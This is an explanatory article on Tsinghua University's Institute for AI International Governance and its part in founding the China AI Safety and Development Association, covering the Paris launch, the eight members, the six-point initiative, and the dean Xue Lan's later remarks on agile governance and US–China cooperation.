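# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association

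## What are the institute and the association, and why did China want a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes?

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit, it helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, and says its purpose is to represent China in dealings with them. Much of the public information about both bodies comes from the institute's own web pages.

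### The institute and its dean

Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020 as a university-level research body, according to the institute's *Overview*. The *Overview* gives its purposes as raising Tsinghua's academic and policy influence abroad and providing "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. The second purpose means that the institute takes part in Chinese diplomacy as well as studying it.

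The Tsinghua institute researches policy, not engineering. Elmgren and Guest (2024) surveyed its work in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They found research on China's rules for algorithms, lessons from the European Union's AI Act, and American AI policy toward China, as well as some on promoting China's AI industry. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the academic committee. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is honorary president. Fu also leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which shares several people with the Tsinghua institute and runs an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. That dialogue had reached its tenth round by mid-2024, so these foreign contacts existed before China had a safety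 institute.

The institute's main regular event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The first, in December 2020, had 70 guests, according to I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024), and the United Nations Development Programme was a supporting partner. The 2023 forum included a session on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and someone from the American developer Anthropic took part. The forum then went abroad, to Singapore in December 2024 and to the University of Melbourne in November 2025. In Melbourne, the ethics organisation Globethics chaired a panel on collective action for AI safety, according to its *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025). But the overall theme that year was inclusion, and safety has been one of several subjects at the forums.

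The institute lists the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, as a partner alongside the development programme. It also has a formal tie to the United Nations University, the UN's research arm. I-AIIG's *UNU HUB* describes a joint hub on ethical AI that emphasises practical help for the Global South and has the institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, as one of its two coordinators. In July 2026 the institute co-hosted an official side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

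Xue Lan, the institute's dean, links most of these organisations. He took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, taught at George Washington University, and held senior posts at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile from July of that year, still lists him as dean of both the institute and Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. Brookings, where Xue is a nonresident fellow, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post to China's cabinet. He has also signed international warnings about extreme risks from AI.

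Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the science ministry. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The norms call for people to have the right to shut down an AI system at any time, and one clause reads "Ensure that AI is always under human control." CSET points out that the document has no enforcement mechanism or penalties. Xue's own influence also seems to be advisory, in that he is close to the people who write Chinese AI policy but cannot compel anyone to follow it.

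### What an AI safety institute does

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes early institutes like these as government-backed technical bodies whose functions are technical research, standard-setting, and cooperation at home and abroad. They specialise in safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something dangerous or is inclined to. The British institute, for example, planned to test whether language models make it easier for novices to launch cyberattacks. Both institutes also worked on "safety cases", a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

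The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. Both founding institutes have since changed their names, to the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, but institutes of this type are still called "AI safety institutes."

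Later members of the group are rather different. The European Union sends its AI Office, a regulator that does almost no research, to meetings of the institutes. Canada, France and India each divided the work among several existing organisations instead of building a new one. So by the time China made its choice, a counterpart did not have to be a testing laboratory.

### The network that met without China

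A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the first summit, at Bletchley, and China signed the summit's declaration, which included a promise to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. China also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but did not sign when other governments there committed to a network of safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

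China's lack of an institute can't fully explain why it wasn't invited. Kenya and Australia were invited, and Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the week the network met, that neither country had an institute and that Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement.

Elmgren and Guest emphasized domestic rivalry in explaining why China had neither built an institute nor been invited to join the group of countries that had. Beijing and Shanghai each had a local body that wanted promotion to the national level, and foreign institutes varied too much to provide a model for choosing between them. Elmgren and Guest also thought pride played a part. A country that wants to lead on AI governance may not like to copy an American and British invention, and being left out of the group after copying it would be even worse.

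Others suspected that the organisers preferred "like-minded" partners. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a writer who attended events there, describes the Chinese delegation's view that the network, under President Biden, was a way to standardise AI model testing within the West and so create de facto rules without China. The delegation was an interested party, but its view has some support in reports that American officials had opposed inviting China to Bletchley.

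These accounts are compatible, and fear of a snub makes more sense if a snub was likely. But the reason is not publicly known. DigiChina considered much the same explanations and concluded that the "back story remains unclear."

Elmgren and Guest argued that without an official counterpart, foreign institutes had to guess which Chinese organisations were influential, and no single body had a mandate to coordinate the interested parties in China or take a question to the leadership. Singer and colleagues think the government backed a counterpart mainly because it wanted to join the global discussion, even one held outside the United Nations, its preferred forum. The scientists and policy scholars who pushed for a counterpart were also motivated by concern about catastrophic risks from AI, which several of them had been warning about for years. They and the government may therefore have wanted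 the body to do different things.

### From a conference panel to a slide at the United Nations

Interest in a Chinese AI safety institute first became public in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded research institute. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel about AI safety, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute. In July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is also at Tsinghua, publicly called for one.

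That same month the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, the meeting at which the leadership set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. The decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in a passage on public safety threats such as pandemics, but did not specify which AI risks the system should address. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, which are quite different from the British institute's concerns, although a provincial official writing in *People's Daily* did call for research on "frontier safety technology". Advocates of a Chinese institute could read the plenum as permission to build one, but not as an instruction to do so.

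Bids to become China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes followed, or were already under way. In July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a municipal testing body opened an AI safety governance laboratory in Shanghai. In September, several organisations set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Zeng had already announced a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, with a website only in English.

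In a September 2024 talk at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as China's rough equivalent of a safety institute, according to Singer and colleagues. That name is a literal translation of the Chinese name the association adopted five months later. DigiChina also found a website that was using the Chinese name by that September, with no people or organisations attached to it. Someone had evidently chosen the name, and perhaps decided on a network instead of a single institute, well before any announcement. In late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still telling DigiChina's analysts that no counterpart had been announced.

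Elmgren and Guest searched English and Chinese sources for government-linked organisations that already did some of the work of the British and American institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published in October 2024, lists five as the most promising for foreigners to approach. I-AIIG was included only for international cooperation, and TC260, a national standards committee, for standards. The other three (the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) had done work in all three functions. Elmgren and Guest judged I-AIIG less like a safety institute than some of the others because it did no technical research. They included it because of its forum, its part in unofficial diplomacy and the standing of Xue and Fu with Chinese policymakers.

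### The eight members

Four of those five ended up in the association, I-AIIG by way of its university, while TC260 did not. The membership that DigiChina copied from the association's website in February 2025 is the same as the one in I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from July 2026:

- Tsinghua University, home of the institute and the association's listed point of contact
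- Peking University, where Yang Yaodong's laboratory works on keeping AI systems in line with human values
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops large models and hosts perhaps the most prestigious AI conference in China
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer that also publishes safety tests, including one for help with biological and chemical weapons
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that organised the Paris launch together with I-AIIG
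- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng Yi is a professor
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that has evaluated AI products since 2018
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), under the same ministry, which provides research and support services to government and industry

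CCID had little to do with AI in particular, and Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or to represent industrial development among members who care more about safety.

The list includes neither of the two municipal bodies, but it does include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's home institute, so people from both camps are represented. Singer and colleagues think the coalition was designed this way to spare the government from picking a winner. Geopolitechs gives a less flattering explanation, that Chinese research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and the government was undecided.

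### Safety, security and the order of the words

The word for "safety" in the association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, is 安全 (*anquan*), which also means "security". The Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity" both contain it, and Chinese work on AI *anquan* covers much that a British or American safety institute would consider outside its remit. For example, the Beijing Academy's evaluation platform has a "safety and values" category that checks both whether a model will produce material for cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party. DigiChina takes *anquan* in the association's name to mean safety in the international sense, because the association was set up to deal with foreign AI safety institutes. In other Chinese documents, readers have to judge the meaning from the risks discussed.

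The association's Chinese name puts development (发展, *fazhan*) before *anquan*, while its official English name puts safety first. The pairing is standard. Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on the two. Singer and colleagues suggest that the reversal may have been deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home.

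That is plausible, since the English name was intended for foreign safety institutes, but it is an inference, and early English usage was inconsistent. Zeng's slide for an international audience put development first. Fu Ying called the body a "network", which is what the Chinese word means, instead of an "association". I-AIIG's own English report on the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts development first in the headline and safety first in the closing paragraph.

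## What part did the institute play in founding the association in Paris?

The institute belongs to the association only as part of Tsinghua University, alongside other Tsinghua bodies that were also involved. The published membership lists name the university rather than the institute, including the lists on the institute's own website from the day after the launch and from July 2026.

The institute organised the association's launch on 11 February 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue Lan chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Among outside sources, Singer and colleagues name the same two organisers, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, also reports that Xue made the introduction.

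Singer and colleagues found that the association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and they call the university the association's "clear intellectual and organizational nucleus." This is good evidence of Tsinghua's role but weaker evidence of I-AIIG's, because two other groups at the university were also involved. Andrew Yao heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which does technical work on AI, and its College of AI. He also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which, unlike I-AIIG, is itself a member of the association. Fu Ying has a separate base in the Center for International Security and Strategy. When the association held an event in Shanghai in July 2026, I-AIIG listed itself, Yao's information sciences institute and Fu's centre as separate co-hosts.

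The institute and the association overlap more in their people than as organisations. Singer and colleagues profile Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi as notable figures in building the association. Three of them have titles at the institute, but only Xue runs it. Yao chairs its academic committee and Fu is its honorary president, so counting everything they did as the institute's work would overstate the institute's role.

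"Core founding member" is accurate for Tsinghua but too strong for the institute. It's not publicly known who drafted the association's documents, chose its members or took the idea to the government. Just before the launch, DigiChina found that the association's website listed ten "experts" without stating their roles, and named no director. The site later featured leaders from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT as well as Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which has the same authors as the Carnegie study. The institute may well have done much of the preparation, given Xue's access to officials, but the public evidence covers only the launch.

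### The launch event

The event was almost certainly titled "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", the name given by I-AIIG and by a Chinese press report, Newsgd's *World leaders seek common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025). Singer and colleagues call it "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", but their appendix shows that this is the title of an initiative the association released at the event. The institute's title, which does not mention safety, suited a summit where some Chinese attendees felt that the emphasis had moved from safety to development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs.

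I-AIIG says more than 60 experts took part, more than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online. It is the only source for these figures. The online audience watched through several outlets, including the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Participants came from Oxford, Cambridge, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brookings, Carnegie and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The institute's list of organisations includes no foreign AI safety institute, although the association's stated purpose was to deal with those institutes.

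Xue told the audience that the association would help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles the Chinese government issued in October 2023. This tied the association to existing Chinese foreign policy. Xue also cited a 2024 joint statement by France and China on AI governance. *Paris AI Summit*, a CGTN report from the event (ap Dafydd, 2025), quotes Xue as saying that global governance matters because people can still decide "How far can we go and how quickly should we go."

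Yao gave the keynote. By the institute's account, Yao praised the Chinese developer DeepSeek for making large models cheaper, said that AI brings many risks as well as opportunities, and described Chinese research on AI safety as booming, with growing teams. Yao had given a starker warning seven months earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," as Singer and colleagues report. Either Yao spoke more mildly in Paris or the institute's summary omitted the stronger remarks.

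The other Chinese speakers covered law, technology, industry and standards:

- Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, described plans for AI legislation that would define AI, sort it by risk and provide remedies for damage. Shen later told a questioner that attention to security should create good conditions for innovation and should not be an excuse to sacrifice development.
- Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, set out five levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that thinks like a human: pretrained language models, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception, and consciousness. Tang placed current systems between the second and third levels, and called for safety strategies for models, individuals and nations.
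- Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory for evaluating AI systems, talked mostly about uses of AI in farming, business and medicine.
- Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, listed Chinese plans and standards, along with a safety benchmark for large models and a set of voluntary commitments by industry.

In the institute's summary, only the two foreign speakers talked about extreme risks directly. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had raised the idea of a Chinese institute in Beijing the previous June, argued that companies and governments were racing toward AGI with too little research on how to control it. He wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as new drugs and nuclear plants must.

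Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, separated risks by who could deal with them. He considered deepfakes and misinformation mainly a matter for each country's own laws, while dealing with loss of control over frontier AI depends on coordination among the few countries that can build it. He thought the United Nations had only a limited role in that coordination and that a global network of AI safety institutes would be a better foundation. This was a strong argument for the association's existence, and he made it more clearly than the hosts did.

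The audience asked mostly about developing countries. Yao suggested sending their students and scholars to technologically advanced regions and asked the media to report more of these countries' views.

### The six proposals

The association also used the event to release an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), from a regulatory news service, confirms the release of a six-point document. Oddly, the institute's own long report on the day does not mention it. The text is public because Singer and colleagues printed it in English and Chinese. In substance, the association proposed that:

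1. The United Nations should be the central platform for consultations on AI governance, while AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. The international community should keep up with the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models."
2. Countries should work together against disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime, while respecting international and local law.
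3. Scientists and governments should agree on what the risks are and where to draw red lines. They should also fix "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. Countries should invest more in safety research.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share information about safety standards, regulation and research, and standards organisations should collaborate.
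5. Governments should make AI safer, more controllable and more reliable by technical means. The association suggested international research networks, expert panels to identify and assess global risks, and exchanges of research and tools.
6. Countries that lead in AI should help developing ones to govern it, through infrastructure, platforms for cooperation and facilities for safety testing.

The third proposal, on red lines and early warning thresholds, deals most explicitly with catastrophic risk. A red line is a limit that AI systems or their developers must never cross, and an early warning threshold is a point before that limit at which someone should raise the alarm. The first proposal's clause on dangerous models is nearly as ambitious, since it implies that somebody would judge which models are dangerous and have the power to stop them. The expert panels in the fifth proposal could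 serve the same purpose. Terrorist use of AI could also be catastrophic, but the second proposal lists it alongside disinformation and does not mention weapons.

Only the last proposal is mainly about development, and even there the Chinese text is about helping poorer countries govern AI safely. The initiative therefore focuses more on safety than the event's title or most of its speeches did.

The Chinese version calls for "early warning" (预警, *yujing*) about systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks but, unlike the English, has no word for "thresholds". This is an important weakness because a tester can measure a model against a threshold, whereas "early warning" could mean almost anything. The difference may come from loose translation, but foreign readers who quote the English are quoting a more exact proposal than the Chinese one.

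None of the six proposals binds the association's own members. The association "encourages", "supports", "urges" and "calls on" others to act, but it sets no deadlines and names no organisation responsible for anything. A new coalition's launch statement was never likely to contain hard obligations, but two members, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build large models, and the association could have had them promise to test those models against agreed red lines. Concordia AI reports that seventeen Chinese companies had made voluntary promises about their own conduct in December 2024, including dedicated safety teams and rigorous testing.

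The initiative keeps the UN, China's preferred forum, at the centre, but it also gives the safety institutes a job of their own.

### Fu Ying's account of the association

The best-known presentation of the association in Paris took place on 10 February, a day before the launch and at a different event. Fu Ying joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a forum of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. Another panellist was Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts surveyed the evidence on AI risks. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and admitted not having finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages.

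When asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu replied that it had an equivalent, a network set up with government support, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She said that China had many departments, institutions and companies working on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part and share what they knew. The BBC also reported Fu joking that there were lots of institutes already. This is a more diplomatic version of the explanation that the government did not want to choose one institute over the others.

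Fu (2025) repeated most of this in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an article published in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, the day after the launch. Fu described two levels of Chinese concern about AI. The first is the risk from applications already spreading through finance, health care and city management, which China handles with regulation and technical fixes. The second is the risk from future AI, which needs international cooperation. Fu added geopolitics as a third level, and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation."

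The two accounts differ slightly. In the version from Fu's centre, China pays attention to international discussions about "AGI risks", but the newspaper article refers to the risks of "generative AI" instead. An editor may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, but the change makes the article a weaker statement of Chinese interest in extreme risks than the centre's record.

Fu had low hopes for cooperation with the United States. In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a news report for the same paper, Zhao quotes Fu as saying that the two countries could always find a way to "control the machine" if they worked together, but that the machine would probably win if they could not get along. Fu traced the thought to a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

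Fu gave these remarks as a former diplomat and Tsinghua scholar. Neither the article nor the centre's account mentions the institute, so the press coverage Fu brought the association is not evidence that the institute played a part in it. Fu's standing in the association is also informal. Singer and colleagues found no mention of Fu on its website, though in AI Frontiers they call Fu its "primary public spokesperson."

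An exchange about open-source AI, which developers release for others to download, inspect and modify, drew the headlines. Most Chinese companies favour open-source AI. Fu argued that openness lets people find and fix safety problems sooner, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. Bengio answered that criminals can misuse open models, but conceded that problems are easier to spot in DeepSeek's open system than in ChatGPT. Both Fu and the BBC reported this concession. The BBC called the exchanges "heated", while Fu's centre called the discussion "lively".

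Fu and Bengio were arguing about different dangers. Fu's point applies to unintended flaws, which outsiders can help find, while Bengio's applies to people who want to do harm, who would find a well-tested open model just as useful. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. This complicates the association's own initiative, released the next day, because curbing the spread of dangerous models would mean not releasing some of them openly. Fu acknowledged that open source carries risks but did not suggest where the limit should be.

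## What has the institute told foreign audiences about AI safety in China since the launch?

The association held no major public event for five months after Paris. In July 2025 it ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China's main AI event. No main forum or plenary there had focused on safety before, according to *Special Edition*, Concordia AI's conference recap. Participants included Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about AI. An official confirmed that the government supported the association, which released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments by companies.

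The plenary was the association's, and Xue was one of many experts there. Among the speakers, Concordia AI singled out Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI in areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The institute also helped organise two events in its own name that month. One was a roundtable in Geneva on preventing catastrophic risks from AI, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable* describes. The other was a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, which it co-hosted with partners including Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. The workshop's rules barred participants from attributing remarks, so there is no public record of what the institute's people said.

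### Delhi and Washington

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the institute's staff worked for the Chinese side, not for the association. Liang Zheng, the vice dean, was the Chinese expert in a working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". He joined several rounds of consultations beforehand and made recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to I-AIIG (2026), which credits the science ministry as its source. Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher, travelled with the delegation as an expert and attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. The institute's report does not describe Liang's recommendations or mention the association.

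China kept a lower profile in Delhi than in Paris. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller delegation, fewer announcements, and speeches that largely repeated old positions, and suggests the Chinese New Year holiday as one possible reason. Other participants also paid little attention to frontier safety. The governments' final declaration did not mention frontier AI, and the United States rejected global governance of AI outright.

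Xue's most prominent foreign appearance was at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders on 30 April 2026. The other speakers were Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) includes a transcript of Xue's exchanges with Sanders. The institute identified Xue as its dean, but he spoke as an individual scholar and introduced himself as a lifelong student of science and technology policy. He did not mention the association.

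Sanders asked whether the world had come together to deal with the threat from AI, what China was doing to regulate it, and how the United States and China could cooperate. Xue's answers are the clearest short summary of what he tells foreign audiences.

### "Agile" and "adaptive" governance

Xue told Sanders that China tries to balance innovation and safety, and that it does so in an "agile" and "adaptive" way. By agile governance he means three habits:

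- Regulators should act quickly and accept that a rule will have holes in it. Regulation is always slower than technology, so a government that waits until its rules are accurate and comprehensive will be too late. It can fill the holes afterwards.
- Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together.
- Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

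Under adaptive governance, China built its AI rules in stages rather than writing one overarching AI law. It started with general principles as guidelines, and later passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, which gave AI systems a legal framework. Then it added regulations as new kinds of AI appeared, such as the temporary measures on generative AI that followed large language models, and it updates these from time to time. Xue counted the companies' voluntary commitments as another layer. He said the system "still has weaknesses and problems" but had supported AI development in a balanced way.

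This approach works well when mistakes are reversible. If a rule on labelling AI-generated videos has a loophole, the government can close it next year with little harm done. The approach is much less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where the first failure could be irreversible. Xue's exception for clear dangers only partly deals with this, since he also told Sanders that people may not see AI risks ahead of time, and a regulator can't apply the exception to a danger no one has noticed.

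Xue favours rules both to prevent disaster and to help people adopt new technology. In a 2026 speech at a Tsinghua conference, published in English as *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he compared today's language models to the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after governments and businesses had supplied roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws. He made the same comparison in June at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting. 钛媒体's *薛澜达沃斯警示* (2026) reports that he also complained there that people were paying too much attention to the contest between frontier models and too little to how slowly organisations were adopting them.

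When Xue says that governance lags behind AI, he may be thinking of a model that escapes control, or of a hospital that can't use a good diagnostic tool because nobody has settled who is liable. Foreign listeners who care mostly about catastrophic risk could easily hear only the first meaning.

### Why international efforts fall short

On Capitol Hill, Xue said that countries had been trying to cooperate through the AI summits, the United Nations, and regional and bilateral initiatives, but that these efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, the technology changes much faster than governance does (the "pacing problem"), and geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design safeguards together.

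Xue proposes agile governance to address the pacing problem within one country. It's hard to see how it would work between countries, since no international body can issue a rough rule quickly and correct it a year later.

Xue came closer to addressing this difficulty in an essay for Chinese readers that October, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) ("The current state of global AI governance and its opportunities"). He wrote that the UN has legitimacy but is poor at execution, the summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry self-regulation is flexible but not accountable to the public. He saw a need for something in between, with both legitimacy and the ability to act. China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Xue called it an important step toward filling that gap.

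He proposed that the UN concentrate on functions such as helping countries build capacity, that standards bodies and national research institutes handle technical questions, and that the great powers negotiate the most sensitive issues directly or in small groups. He acknowledged that this division would add to the fragmentation unless "interface rules" settled how a technical standard gains recognition at the UN, or how a deal between two powers becomes a rule for everyone.

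### The "AI race" and emergency protocols

Xue told Sanders that it is inaccurate to describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. He said American and Chinese companies lead now, but a disruptive innovation could put companies from other countries ahead in a few years. He said the real race is among companies everywhere to provide better models while minimising the risks to society.

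This is not a very strong argument. Companies can be racing now even if the leaders may change, and companies in a hurry can cut corners on safety whatever country they come from. Governments also behave as if there were a race. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026 that he still intended to outpace China. Xue ended his own Tsinghua speech by discussing how to gain "a genuine advantage" in a long-term competition, though he meant a competition between whole industrial and social systems, not just models.

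Xiao Qian, another vice dean of the institute, has made a better case against the race story. She usually writes on this subject as deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In May 2026, she objected mainly that the story does harm by creating incentives against safety and increasing mistrust, according to the summary in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That can be true even if the race is real. In September, Xiao (2026) accepted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that competition would continue and argued for practical cooperation alongside it.

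Xue gave Sanders a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the race argument: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols. He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI, which he described as a shared interest.

He did not explain what an emergency protocol would contain. Xiao was more specific, suggesting technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises simulating incidents, and ways for the two governments to communicate when something goes wrong. One of her reasons was that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Such a channel is one of the more realistic requests because it requires little trust and no agreement about who is ahead.

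The two governments have since moved in this direction. They agreed in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, and after the September summit the White House announced regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving superintelligence, as Lee reports. No public evidence connects these steps to Xue's appearance in Washington, and other Chinese scholars and American experts had proposed much the same thing.

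### Geneva and "safe zones"

The institute next addressed a large foreign audience in Geneva on 6 July 2026, when it and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, co-hosted their side event at the UN dialogue. Nearly 200 people attended, according to I-AIIG (2026). The listed participants included China's deputy ambassador to the UN in Geneva, and Xue represented the institute.

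Xue objected to excluding researchers from scientific work because of their nationality. He proposed "safe zones" for international collaboration in fields that serve the common good, such as AI safety, and asked national AI safety research institutions to work together more closely.

The idea appeals most for research that is harmless to share, such as methods for making models more honest, and is harder to apply where safety work overlaps with military secrets. Thoroughly testing whether a model can help attack a power grid requires knowing how to attack power grids, and neither government will want to share that knowledge with the other. At least in the institute's summary, Xue did not say where the boundary of a safe zone would lie.

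Two days later the institute held its own closed-door roundtable on frontier AI, with more than 40 participants. I-AIIG (2026) lists a panel on safety and evaluation that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sits on the institute's academic committee. According to the published summary, the panel discussed whether current model evaluations are effective, but the summary doesn't include anyone's conclusions.

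### Two events on one day in Shanghai

On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, the institute co-hosted a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, which the association organised. That day it also ran a much larger public forum under its own name.

More than 70 people took part in the evening dialogue. I-AIIG, the only detailed source, says they included science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, South Korea, Singapore, India and the Netherlands. The association promised more exchanges with AI safety institutions abroad.

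Yao opened the dialogue by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He also described his team's work on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) and automated evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, the deputy director of Yao's institute, then gave a talk on safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Such models generally grade an organisation's practices on a scale from improvised to systematic.

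Xue's talk was about assessing countries' AI capability. It was policy research and did not cover whether any particular model was dangerous. The technical work came from Yao's institute and the Shanghai laboratory.

Xue was probably drawing on the World AI Capacity Index, since he presented a consultation draft of it at the institute's own forum that day. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the index covers 92 countries and defines AI capacity as the ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It has six dimensions:

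- knowledge creation
- technology diffusion
- value generation
- strategic governance
- regulatory capacity
- adaptive learning

The index combines AI development and governance in a single assessment instead of ranking countries on each separately. This fits Xue's view that institutions are part of what makes a technology useful. Combining the two also means a country with excellent laboratories and weak regulators could do reasonably well, depending on the weights, which the institute's summary does not give. The draft's main findings are that capability is very unequal between countries and that in many of them AI development is outpacing governance.

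An index like this could help the UN or a development agency decide where regulators need support. It can't replace a safety evaluation, because a high score for regulatory capacity would show that a country has the institutions to deal with a dangerous model, but not whether its companies had built one.

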